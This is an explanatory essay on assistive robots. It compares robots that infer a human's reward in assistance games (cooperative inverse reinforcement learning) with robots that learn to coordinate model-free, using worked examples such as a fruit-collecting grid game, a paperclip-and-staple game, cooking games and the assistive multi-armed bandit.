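# Reward inference in assistance games compared with model-free coordination

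## What separates a robot that infers a human's reward from one that only learns to coordinate?

An assistive robot (a term that includes software in this field) has to help a person without being told everything the person wants. A machine that unloads a dishwasher faces this problem when it picks a drawer for the forks, as does desktop software when it guesses which folder its user means to open. Engineers can build such a helper in two broad ways. They can give it an explicit estimate of what the person wants, which it revises as the person acts and uses to plan its own actions. Or they can train it on many practice tasks until it coordinates well with a partner, without ever writing down a model of the person.

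The standard mathematical setting for the first design is the assistance game, a cooperative game in which the human and robot share one reward function that only the human knows. It is also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who introduced CIRL with three colleagues, distinguishes the two terms. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), he called CIRL the simplest base case of a wider class of assistance games, but the distinction matters little for what follows.

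The rest of the vocabulary comes from the theory of sequential decisions. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the person, the robot and the objects are. An action is what an agent does on its turn. A reward is a number that scores a state and the actions in it, and the agent's task is to maximize the sum of these numbers over time. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next. States, actions and rewards, together with a rule for how actions change the state, make up a Markov decision process, the usual model of planning in AI. If the agent cannot see part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

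An assistance game has two agents, a human and a robot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) lets both see the state and each other's actions, and gives them the same reward. The robot cannot see θ, the reward parameter that fixes what the human wants, so it has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ.

### Lemons or plums

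In one of the games in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019), two players move around a five-by-five grid that holds ten pieces of fruit. One player knows whether the task is to collect lemons or plums, but the other, the assistant, does not. Both players get +1 for each correct piece and −1 for each wrong one, and the game lasts ten moves.

Take an assistant that starts at 50/50, and suppose (the numbers are only for illustration) that a person who wants lemons steps towards the lemons with probability 0.8, while a person who wants plums does so with probability 0.3. The person steps towards the lemons. Bayes' rule tells the robot to multiply its old probability for each hypothesis by the probability of the observed action under that hypothesis, then to rescale so that the results sum to 1:

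P(lemons | step) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.4 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

A second step toward the lemons raises the belief to about 0.88, while a second step away from them lowers it to about 0.43, slightly below where it began. Picking up a lemon has an expected reward of zero when the belief is 0.5, and about +0.45 when it is 0.73. A reward-inferring robot keeps a belief about θ like this one and chooses actions by their expected reward under that belief.

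The 0.8 and the 0.3 make up the human model, the robot's assumption about how likely each human action is under each θ. Without this model, the robot could not infer anything about θ from the step. Designers usually get such numbers by assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose actions with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such a person "noisily expert" and trace the assumption to work on inverse reinforcement learning from 2007 and 2008.

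How much the robot learns from one step depends heavily on β. Suppose the person can only step towards the lemons or away, and that β = 1 gives the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 above, so the step raises the robot's belief from 0.5 to 0.73. If β doubles while the values of the two moves stay fixed, the probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.16, and the same step raises the belief to 0.86. If β is zero, the person moves at random and the belief stays at 0.5.

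Woodward and colleagues instead trained a model-free robot, which learns its policy by trial and error and has no explicit model of the human or the human's reward. Their assistant was a recurrent neural network (a network with a memory that carries over from one moment to the next). They trained it alongside a second network, the principal, which stood in for the human and received the name of the fruit as an input. The assistant received only an image of its own surroundings. After each batch of games, the training procedure adjusted both networks according to the reward they had earned together, repeating this 40,000 times.

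After training, the assistant has a learned response to its partner's moves. When the partner steps towards the lemons, the assistant's memory changes, which changes the scores for its own five possible moves, and it takes the move with the highest score. No designer entered a 0.8 or a 0.3. The network heads for the lemons after such a step because doing so led to higher reward in training.

A robot that only learns to coordinate may still have something that functions as a belief. In a simpler version of the game, Woodward and colleagues replaced the assistant's recurrent network with one that had no memory. The pair's average score dropped from 4.6 to 4.1, barely above the 4.0 that a principal earned alone. The assistant moved on 80% of its turns but never collected an object. So the memory mattered, presumably because it stored evidence about the task. But the memory has no entry labeled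 "probability of lemons", so a designer who wanted that number would have to find a way to extract it.

### Three degrees of structure

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019), describes three designs, each with more built-in structure than the last, so the choice is not quite binary.

The least structured approach is for the robot to directly learn a policy that maps situations to actions, with the human as another part of the environment. The fruit-collecting assistant works this way.

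A black-box human model falls between reward inference and model-free coordination. It is a network that learns to predict human actions directly, without assuming that they serve a reward. Choudhury and colleagues studied a robot car that shares a road with a human driver. Their model takes in the recent movements of both cars, their current positions and the robot's intended plan, and predicts what the driver will do. The robot then searches for the plan that scores best given that prediction.

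The most structured design treats the human as an agent pursuing an unknown reward, an assumption that Choudhury and colleagues call a theory of mind, a term from psychology. In their driving model, the driver's reward is a weighted sum of features: closeness to other cars, closeness to the lane edges, forward progress, the harshness of the steering and acceleration, and whether the car is still on the road. The form of the reward is fixed in advance, so the robot learns only the weights. It does this by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. It can then predict the driver in a new situation by working out what someone with those weights would do.

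This kind of structure is a bias in the statistical sense. It reduces the amount of data needed, because a few weights are easier to estimate than a whole network, but it rules out any behaviour that no setting of the weights can produce. Choudhury and colleagues tested this tradeoff by directly comparing all three designs against simulated drivers.

Their scheme needs some care when applied to assistants, because an assistant's reward is the human's. The robot car had its own reward, supplied by its designers, and needed to understand the driver only to predict him. A black-box model might correctly predict that the person will keep walking towards the lemons, but that prediction alone would not show whether a lemon in the robot's basket counts as +1 or −1. A robot with such a model therefore needs an objective from somewhere else before it can assist anyone. The theory-of-mind car also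 settled on a single best estimate of the driver's weights, whereas a reward-inferring robot in an assistance game keeps the whole distribution and can therefore distinguish a confident guess from an uncertain one.

### What "model-free" leaves out

The term "model-free" is ambiguous here because a robot that works with a person can model both the physical world and the person. In reinforcement learning, the term usually means that the learner has no explicit model of how its actions change the state of the physical world. A robot can lack such a model and still have beliefs about what its user wants, or have an accurate one but no model of its user.

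In the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, Rohin Shah showed how easily the two senses of "model-free" are confused. The two planning methods in the driving study had an exact model of how the cars move, while the model-free method had to learn the physics as well as the driver from scratch, so Shah did not consider its poor performance a like-for-like result. He suggested instead treating the theory-of-mind method as model-based about the human and the black-box network as model-free about the human, with both having the same knowledge of the physics. The sense about the human is the one relevant to how a robot understands the person it helps.

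A model-free assistant can still be trained on a reward. The fruit-collecting assistant trained on the same reward its partner cared about, +1 for the right fruit and −1 for the wrong one, but it had no access to that reward after training. When a real person is the principal, the assistant receives no score during the game and has to rely on what it sees the person do.

Both designs can use the true reward, but at different times and in different forms. The designer of a reward-inferring robot specifies a family of possible rewards, and the robot infers which one applies while it works. The designer of an assistant like Woodward's chooses a set of training tasks, computes the reward for each, and trains a policy on them. Either way, someone has to decide beforehand what a person might want, and a robot designed to consider only lemons and plums will not work out that its user wants a pear.

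### From hidden goals to trained assistants

Robots designed to infer the human's goal explicitly came first. In 2007 Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, modelled a helper as a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's goal, with applications from organising office work to helping people with dementia. Three years later Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, named such problems hidden-goal Markov decision processes, and a longer treatment by Fern and colleagues (2014) tested the idea on computer games and folder navigation. All this work treated the human as part of the environment, following a fixed policy. Inverse reinforcement learning developed separately and had a different problem. A robot that infers its owner's taste for coffee and adopts that reward as its own will try to drink the coffee itself.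 The 2016 formulation of assistance games instead gave the robot the fixed objective of serving the human's reward, and made the human a second player who may act partly in order to teach. Deep reinforcement learning then made it possible to avoid the explicit calculation, as Woodward and colleagues did. Another study considered people who are still finding out what they like, where a robot would have to model the human's own learning. The retrospective *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* acknowledges that the study avoided this difficulty by using black-box optimisation. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, even count reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its output, as an algorithm for solving assistance games. Work on both approaches continues.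 Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists "AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games" next to "Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards" among recent work, and the robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still updates a Bayesian belief over candidate goals after every human action.

### The claim and its price

The main argument for keeping the explicit belief is that it makes a robot's behaviour easier to reason about. Choudhury and colleagues make a weak version of this argument at the start of their paper, where they suggest that a model-based agent might be able to explain why a decision is the best one. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that designing systems as solutions to assistance games could give people interfaces that are "much more controllable and understandable". His reason was that such a design builds continuing human oversight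 into the mathematics from the start, which is a bit different from saying that anyone can inspect the robot's beliefs.

He saw assistance games primarily as an analytical tool for stating assumptions about human and machine and working out what follows. He did not think that building today's systems as literal solutions to such games would do much to reduce the gravest risks from advanced AI, because current Bayesian inference cannot track the kinds of uncertainty that a highly capable system would need to track. There are therefore two versions of the claim to test. One is that researchers can prove useful things about reward-inferring robots as a class. The other is that a particular robot, in a particular kitchen, is easier to predict and correct because it has a belief about the human's reward.

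The usual drawback of inferring a human's reward is that the robot depends on a model of the human. Fern and colleagues acknowledged that their framework spares developers from hand-coding a response to every situation but still requires them to supply a model of the person or a way of learning one. Shah adds in the Alignment Newsletter that the robot needs an assumption about what human feedback means and a space of possible rewards that contains the right one. He thought the space would probably not contain it in practice.

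In the fruit example, suppose the lemons lie on the way to the plums, so that a person steps towards the lemons with probability 0.8 whichever fruit they want. Those steps then give no information about which fruit the person wants. A robot that still assumes a probability of 0.8 if they want lemons and 0.3 if they want plums will be over 99% sure they want lemons after five steps towards them.

A model-free robot can still misread what people want, even though it has no such table of likelihoods to get wrong. When Woodward and colleagues replaced the principal network with ten people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout in 12% of games. In the remaining games the pairs averaged 4.7, about the same as the 4.6 that assistants reached with their training partners, so the loss came from misreading what people wanted and not from poor coordination afterwards. Woodward and colleagues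 attribute this to co-adaptation, in which the assistant had learned to read the habits of one particular partner. If they are right, those habits served as its implicit human model.

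## How does a reward-inferring robot choose its actions?

For a single piece of fruit, the robot can find the action with the highest expected reward in one line of arithmetic. Planning over several moves is harder, because the robot will learn more about θ from the person's later actions, and because a person who knows the robot is learning may act differently from one who works alone. The assistance game combines both complications into one problem that a planner can solve, at least in principle.

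### The game, and one round of it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by its parts. The right-hand column lists those parts for the fruit game, assuming both players can see the whole grid.

| Part | Meaning | In the fruit game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Where the players and the remaining fruit are |
| A_H, A_R | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Each player's possible moves |
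| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | How moves change the positions and remove fruit |
| Θ | The possible values of θ | Lemons or plums |
| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward that both players get | +1 for the right fruit, −1 for the wrong one |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and each θ | A random layout, and 50/50 between the fruits |
| γ | A discount factor from 0 to 1: a reward t steps away counts γ^t as much | γ = 1 if all ten moves count equally |

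Each game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. The human sees θ. The robot doesn't, but it knows P₀ and uses it as its prior. In each round, both players observe the state and choose their actions. They receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ, and each sees the other's action. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ from the human's action, T produces the next state, and another round begins with the same θ.

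The reward the robot receives counts towards its score, but the robot does not observe it. Its policy takes only past states and actions as input. If the robot could observe its reward after picking up a lemon, it would know θ immediately and have nothing left to infer.

The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the definition of an assistance game requires neither. They share a reward, and the robot earns more of it when its belief about that reward is more accurate.

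### Two players, one planner

Games in which the players know different things are usually very hard to solve. The robot has to interpret the human's action, but that action depends on what she thinks the robot believes, which depends on how the robot interpreted her earlier actions, and so on. Solving decentralized POMDPs, the general class of these games, is NEXP-complete, and algorithms for it can take doubly exponential time.

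An assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that is visible to both players, but not θ. Before each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule that lists what to do for every possible θ, such as "if you want lemons, step left; if you want plums, step up". The human then takes the action the rule lists for her θ.

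The coordinator is a single agent facing an ordinary POMDP with |S|·|Θ| hidden states, one for each pair (s, θ). A fruit game with 1,000 layouts and two fruits, for example, has 2,000 hidden states. The coordinator can simulate the two players, so for any pair of policies they could follow, it has a policy that earns the same total reward. In a general decentralized POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include everything each player had privately observed so far, which causes the extra exponential.

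The reduction also shows that the robot needs to remember only its belief about θ. An optimal agent in a POMDP can choose its actions using only its belief about the hidden state. The coordinator can see s, so only θ is uncertain, and the robot has seen the same evidence about θ as the coordinator. Therefore, in some optimal pair of policies, the robot's action depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, and the human's action depends only on those two things and θ. A robot that is 73% sure of lemons, for example, doesn't need to remember which steps led to that belief. A summary like this, which loses nothing relevant, is called a sufficient statistic.

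The belief is right only if the human follows the rule the coordinator assigned her, though, and a real person has received no such rule. In this construction, the robot already has a model of the human because the coordinator wrote her rule. If the rule sends lemon-lovers left and plum-lovers up, the robot can infer from one step to the left that she loves lemons.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an optimal pair as the best that human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ. They note that computing it doesn't "solve" the game, because it leaves open which pair the two will actually play. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, proves that the two can also end up with a bad pair that neither can improve by changing strategy alone. In his example, a person demonstrates a task in an area without lava,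 and the robot must later decide whether to enter an area with lava. Two values of θ differ only in whether lava is good or bad. The person has several equally good paths, and if she picks among them at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. Because the robot ignores her choice of path, she has no reason to choose carefully. Both would do better if one path meant "lava is good" and another meant "lava is bad".

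*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a person presses a red or a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. Using the red button for the red object seems natural, but the reverse pairing works just as well if both the person and the robot expect it. People tend to converge on the obvious option, but the robot can't work out which option is obvious from the definition of the game.

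### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give an example small enough to solve by hand. A person wants some mixture of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so p paperclips and q staples are worth

θp + (1 − θ)q

Here θ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the robot starts with a uniform prior, under which every value is equally likely. The person moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches her, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each, and the game ends.

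The robot's half of the problem is easy because the robot will learn nothing more and the reward is linear in θ. The expected reward of each option is therefore its reward at m, the mean of the robot's belief about θ. Making 90 staples is worth 90(1 − m), making 50 of each is worth 50, and making 90 paperclips is worth 90m. The robot should make staples when m is below 4/9, paperclips when m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

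Suppose θ = 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If she acts as if she were alone, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02, compared with 1.00 for one of each and 0.98 for two paperclips. A robot that assumes she acts this way can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. Its belief is now uniform from 0 to 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. Together they make 92 staples, worth 92 × 0.51 = 46.92.

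If she instead makes one of each, the same robot infers that θ is exactly 0.5, because a person acting alone would otherwise prefer to make two of the same thing. It then makes 50 of each, so the pair ends up with 51 paperclips and 51 staples, worth 51 whatever θ is. The person gives up 0.02 on her own move and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

For any θ, then, she is really choosing between three totals:

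- two staples lead to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ)
- one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51
- two paperclips lead to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ

Making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). It is better than making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, which means θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). So she should make one of each when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, and she is indifferent at either boundary.

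A robot that knows she follows this rule should interpret her choices differently. One of each now indicates that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, and two staples indicate that it is below 41/92. But the mean of θ after one of each is still 0.5, and the mean after two staples drops only from 0.25 to about 0.22, so the robot's actions stay the same. Each player is therefore doing the best it can given what the other does.

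Teaching adds little on average in this game. Over the uniform prior, it adds about 0.27 to an expected total of 69, because for most values of θ the person prefers one item strongly enough that making two of it already leads the robot to the right choice. The game matters as a counterexample to an assumption in much work on inverse reinforcement learning, that people demonstrate a task as an expert working alone would. Here, a person's best response to a robot that assumes this is to demonstrate differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do so.

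### Demonstrations that teach

A navigation experiment tested how much teaching can help in a larger problem. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then started from a random square and had to collect reward by itself. Each square's reward was a weighted sum of either three or ten features, each measuring closeness to a fixed point on the map. The experimenters drew each weight in θ uniformly between −1 and 1. The robot inferred the weights by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the demonstrator is an expert who makes some random mistakes.

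The experiment compared two simulated humans. The expert simply collected as much reward as possible during the demonstration. The instructive human chose the path τ that maximized

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, and φ_θ is the set of totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone with weights θ. The left-hand term is the reward collected on the way. The right-hand term penalizes paths that would give the robot the wrong impression, and η sets the balance between the two. This works because the robot infers weights by matching feature totals. On one map with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the maximum was and little else. The instructive human visited both.

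Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both humans on the same 500 random values of θ for each number of features. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew θ. The instructive demonstrations cut average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with three features and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten, according to Hadfield-Menell's thesis. The improvement was statistically significant on all their measures (F > 962, p < 0.0001).

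One of those measures was the distance between the inferred and the true rewards. With ten features, it fell only from 15.3 to 13.3, even though regret fell by almost three quarters. The robot apparently did not need an accurate estimate of θ to act well, presumably because many of the remaining errors made little difference to where it should go. The instructive human was a program that knew how the robot would interpret each path. A person would have to guess, so these results are closer to a best case than to what we should expect with real people.

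A follow-up varied the β that the robot assumed, and regret was lowest at intermediate values. In the fruit example, a larger β made each step more informative, but here raising β too far increased regret. At very large β, the robot expects an optimal path, and because many different weights share the same optimal path, the human cannot show which weights are hers.

### A robot that expects to be taught

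The human in that experiment was teaching, but the robot didn't know it. Fisac and colleagues worked out what changes when it does. They call a human pedagogic if she takes account of how her actions will change the robot's belief, and a robot pragmatic if it interprets her actions with that in mind. A literal human, by contrast, acts only to get the task done. Their human also makes mistakes. She is Boltzmann-rational, and the robot updates its belief b accordingly:

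P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

new b(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

Q is the total reward the team can expect from this point on if the human does a_H and the robot does a_R. The human's formula includes a_R because Fisac and colleagues assume she sees the robot's action before choosing her own, reasoning that people can usually tell what a robot is about to do once it starts moving. The important addition is b, the robot's belief. Because Q depends on b, a human action that corrects a mistaken belief has a higher Q, and the human is more likely to take it.

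This is circular. The robot needs Q to interpret the human's action, but Q depends on how the robot will interpret it. Fisac and colleagues deal with the circularity by working backwards from the end of the game and finding, at each step, a Q and an update rule that agree with each other. The robot then picks the a_R that maximizes

Σ_θ b(θ) × Σ_(a_H) P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)

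That is, for each θ the robot averages over what the human might do, then averages over θ according to its belief. Q includes the rewards of later rounds, when the robot will know more, so the robot may prefer an action that leaves it able to find out what the human wants. A related calculation gives the robot in the off-switch game a reason to let a person turn it off.

In one simulated cooking game used to test the method, the human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach then, so a pragmatic robot takes the pause as evidence for soup, and the two finish the meal. A robot that assumes a literal human sees the same actions but fails to work out what she wants.

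In a larger game with four recipes, the robot began with no idea which one the human wanted. The pairs cooked the right recipe this often:

| How reliable the human was | Literal human, robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

A pedagogic human with β = 5 did better than a literal human who never made a mistake. When the human was very erratic, teaching hardly helped, because the robot could not distinguish deliberate signals from mistakes. In all these comparisons, each robot worked with the kind of human it assumed.

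### Planning without searching every rule

The coordinator's POMDP has a modest number of hidden states but a huge number of actions. Each action combines a robot action with a complete decision rule for the human, so there are |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| actions. In a kitchen with bread, meat and tomatoes, where each player can prepare one ingredient or do nothing, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 actions if there are two possible recipes and about 4.2 million if there are ten.

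Most of those rules are ones that no sensible person would follow. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to skip them. A Bellman update is the basic step of planning backwards from the end of a game: it calculates the value of a plan now from the values of its possible continuations. A robot's plan might begin "make meat; if she then makes tomatoes, make bread". Because the human knows both the state and θ, the planner can calculate what each of her actions would be worth to her if the robot followed that plan. It then assumes that she takes the best one:

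value of the plan = reward now + γ × max over a_H of (expected value of the continuation that follows a_H)

The planner does this once for each θ and searches over only the robot's own actions, not over complete rules. The kitchen example has four such actions, regardless of the number of recipes. Malik and colleagues prove that this shortcut never discards the optimal plan and that it cuts the time and memory for each planning step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|.

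The same change lets the planner account for human error. The planner can average over the human's actions, weighting each by how likely she is to take it, instead of taking the maximum. This requires only that these probabilities depend on the values of her actions. Boltzmann-rational humans qualify, as do humans who usually take the best action and otherwise pick at random. This approach is more general than the method of Fisac and colleagues, which covers only Boltzmann-rational humans.

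With two ingredients and two recipes, the standard update took 4.4 seconds to find the robot's optimal policy and the new one took 0.07 seconds. With three recipes, the standard update took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, which is roughly 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the standard update ran out of memory on a machine with 16 GB, while the new one solved the six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds.

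In one game that Malik and colleagues solved, the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. A literal human who wants soup is equally likely to start with any of the three ingredients, and one who wants a sandwich is equally likely to start with bread or meat. If she starts with bread, the robot's belief that she wants a sandwich therefore rises only from 50% to 60%, and it may well make the wrong dish.

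In the optimal solution, the human makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. The robot can infer from this first move which meal she wants. Waiting doesn't delay the sandwich, because the human and robot can each add bread on the next turn to complete it. Across the games compared, the optimal pair always made the right recipe, while the literal pair failed up to half the time. This success again depends on an agreed code. Hadfield-Menell describes a version in which the human makes bread instead of waiting when she wants a sandwich, which identifies the recipe equally well if the robot expects it.

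### A small test with people

To test whether people actually teach in this way, Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one that planned for a pedagogic human and one that assumed a literal human. Each person played four games with each robot. Each game had two to five possible recipes and only two moves to finish, so nobody could succeed without the robot's help.

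Across all the games, the robot that expected teaching did only marginally better (p = 0.08). It had a clear advantage with five recipes and none with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, and 9 found it easier to work with. Many participants said they behaved similarly with both robots, and one had been picking ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. This is some evidence that people teach naturally.

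It is weak evidence, though. The researchers told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer", so the study doesn't show that people would teach unprompted. The participants were aged 18 to 25, and ten of them had a technical background. The advantage with five recipes is based on one game per person with each robot. The researchers call the evidence for the pedagogic approach strong in the paper's appendix, but in the main text they call the study "very preliminary", which seems more accurate.

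### Why exact solutions remain expensive

The pilot games lasted two moves because the researchers could solve longer games only approximately. They had wanted to vary the length, but differences in solution quality would have confounded the comparison.

The new update keeps the number of coordinator actions from growing out of control, but the number of possible robot plans still grows extremely fast with the length of the game, because a plan has to specify a reply to everything the human might do at every step. If the human and the robot have four actions each, there are 4 plans that last one move, 1,024 that last two and about 4.4 trillion that last three. Planners can discard most of these early, and Malik and colleagues used the new update to solve a three-ingredient game in five seconds, while the standard update failed to finish in two hours. But the coordinator's reduction and the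 method of Fisac and colleagues both produce a POMDP or something close to one. Fisac and colleagues point out that solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete even in the simplest case, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems.

The size of Θ is the other difficulty. With six recipes, the robot's belief has six entries. With the ten weights of the navigation experiment, it would have ten billion, even if the planner allowed only ten possible values for each weight. A planner can handle that many only by assuming a simple form for the belief or by sampling from it.

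So larger games need approximate planners. Malik and colleagues adapted two existing planners to use their update. One calculates values only at a selected set of beliefs. Given an hour, it reached the maximum value in cooking games with up to seven ingredients, whereas the unmodified version scored zero with only five ingredients. The other simulates many possible continuations of the game and concentrates on the promising ones. Of the three methods they compared, only this one could solve the six- and seven-ingredient games within 30,000 simulations. A rover game on a five-by-five grid with four rocks, in which each player moved up to two steps per turn, still took up to two hours. Later systems such as AssistanceZero also rely on approximate planning.

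## How can a robot learn to help without inferring reward?

Even an approximate planner needs a list of possible rewards and a human model for interpreting actions as evidence about them. Researchers have tried two ways to build a robot that helps without either. One trains the robot with a partner on their shared score, so that it learns which of the partner's actions to respond to and how. The other replaces the human's reward with a simpler objective that doesn't specify a goal, such as keeping the person's options open.

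### Training on a shared score

The fruit-collecting assistant built by Woodward and colleagues learned from a shared score by Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The scores that the assistant's recurrent network gives its possible moves are estimates of Q, the total reward the pair can expect from then on. The principal has a network of the same kind. In the basic version, the training procedure compares the estimate for each move a player made with a target:

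target = reward just received + γ × (highest Q on the next turn)

It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. During training, each player picks a random move 5% of the time, so it keeps trying moves it currently scores low.

This rule has no term for teaching, but a step that reveals which fruit the principal wants can let the assistant collect more of it a few turns later. Both players receive that reward, so the principal's Q value for such a step rises. Meanwhile, the assistant's Q values come to depend on its memory of the principal's steps.

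Before the fruit game, Woodward and colleagues ran three experiments in which the players collected plain shapes. In the first, both players could see the whole grid. The pair scored 4.6 on average, of which the assistant collected 1.3. This was close to the 4.9 that pairs scored when the assistant could also see the target. The experimenters then subtracted 0.4 from the score for every move the principal made. With this penalty, a principal working alone scored 1.2, while the pair scored 3.6, of which the assistant contributed 3.2. In some games the principal did not move at all, and the assistant still went to the right shapes. It had learned to treat the principal's stillness as evidence of the target, much as the pragmatic robot in the cooking game took a pause to mean that the human wanted soup.

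In the second experiment, each player could see only the squares next to it, and the shapes lay around the edge of the grid. The assistant therefore had to stay close to the principal to learn anything. Trained assistants walked alongside the principal until it did something that revealed the target, then went off to collect shapes by themselves. These pairs averaged 4.7.

The third experiment used a small L-shaped grid with one object, and each of the principal's moves carried a penalty of 0.1. In half of the games the assistant could see whether the object was worth collecting, so the principal had little reason to volunteer that information. An assistant that could not see this learned to move into the principal's view. The principal then walked until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it. Woodward and colleagues describe this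 exchange as a question and an answer. Timing mattered, because the principal did not respond when an assistant that already knew the object's worth wandered into view late in a game.

These behaviours are partly conventions. Each is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners use it. In the second experiment, for example, each trained pair tended to start every game by moving in the same direction, but the direction differed between training runs. An assistant from one run was therefore a worse match for a principal from another.

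The fourth experiment used the fruit game, first with images as input and then with people as principals. After practising both ways of playing, each of the ten participants played 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone. They averaged 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 without it, a small but statistically significant gain. The instructions said that the assistant did not know which fruit to collect and had to learn this from them, which gave them a reason to teach it.

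Learning from images was also unreliable. With two separate Q-networks, each one has to predict rewards that come partly from the other player's moves, which it cannot see and which keep changing as the other player learns. Woodward and colleagues reduced this problem by training a single estimate for the pair:

Q(both players) ≈ V + A(assistant) + A(principal)

V is the value of the situation to the pair, and each player's A measures how much worse a move is than that player's best one. V is not needed after training, because each player can choose its move from its own A. Even so, 64% of training runs failed, compared with 75% for separate networks. At a 64% failure rate, it takes about 28 runs to get ten usable pairs.

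Training requires the true reward for every task, but the deployed assistant has only its view of the grid, its memory and the habits it learned with its partner. Woodward and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant can learn only from the kinds of behaviour that emerged in training.

### A person who is still learning what they like

The principal always knew which fruit to collect, but people often don't know what they want until they have tried it, as when someone rearranges a desk several times to see what works. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person who is still learning what they want.

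In a multi-armed bandit, a player chooses between several options, called arms, without knowing their average payouts. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm in each round, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. The human sees the payout, but the robot sees only her suggestions. The pair tries to minimize regret, the expected payout they lose compared with always pulling the best arm.

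Besides its belief about θ, the robot now needs a belief about what the human believes, because her suggestions depend on the payouts she has seen. Suppose there are four arms that pay either 1 or 0, and the robot has pulled each one 12 times. Each arm could have paid out 0 to 12 times, so there are 13⁴ = 28,561 possible records, and each would leave her with different beliefs about the arms. The robot would need a probability for every record, whereas in the fruit game it needed only two. It would also have to plan for how these probabilities might change.

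In a retrospective, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan recalls that the POMDP solvers of the time tracked such beliefs explicitly and scaled very badly with their size. The team instead trained a recurrent network, expecting it to track the necessary information implicitly. In each round, the network received the last arm it had pulled and the human's new suggestion, and output a probability of pulling each arm.

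For each game, the training procedure drew random payout rates for four arms and simulated a human who learned about them over 50 rounds. After each batch of 5,000 games, a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, made the network more likely to repeat choices that had led to higher payouts. Training ran for 100 batches. Chan later ran a conventional POMDP solver for hours on some of the problems to confirm that the network had found optimal policies.

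The robot needs the payouts only in simulation. Once deployed, it acts on its own past choices and the human's suggestions. But the simulation must also include a human, and someone has to decide how she learns. Training therefore depends on a model of the human, even though the robot contains no explicit one.

### What happens if the robot treats a learner as an expert?

Chan and colleagues proved that a wrong assumption about learning can cause losses that never stop. If a person already knows which arm is best and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can pull the arm she has suggested most often, and its total expected regret will be finite however long the game lasts.

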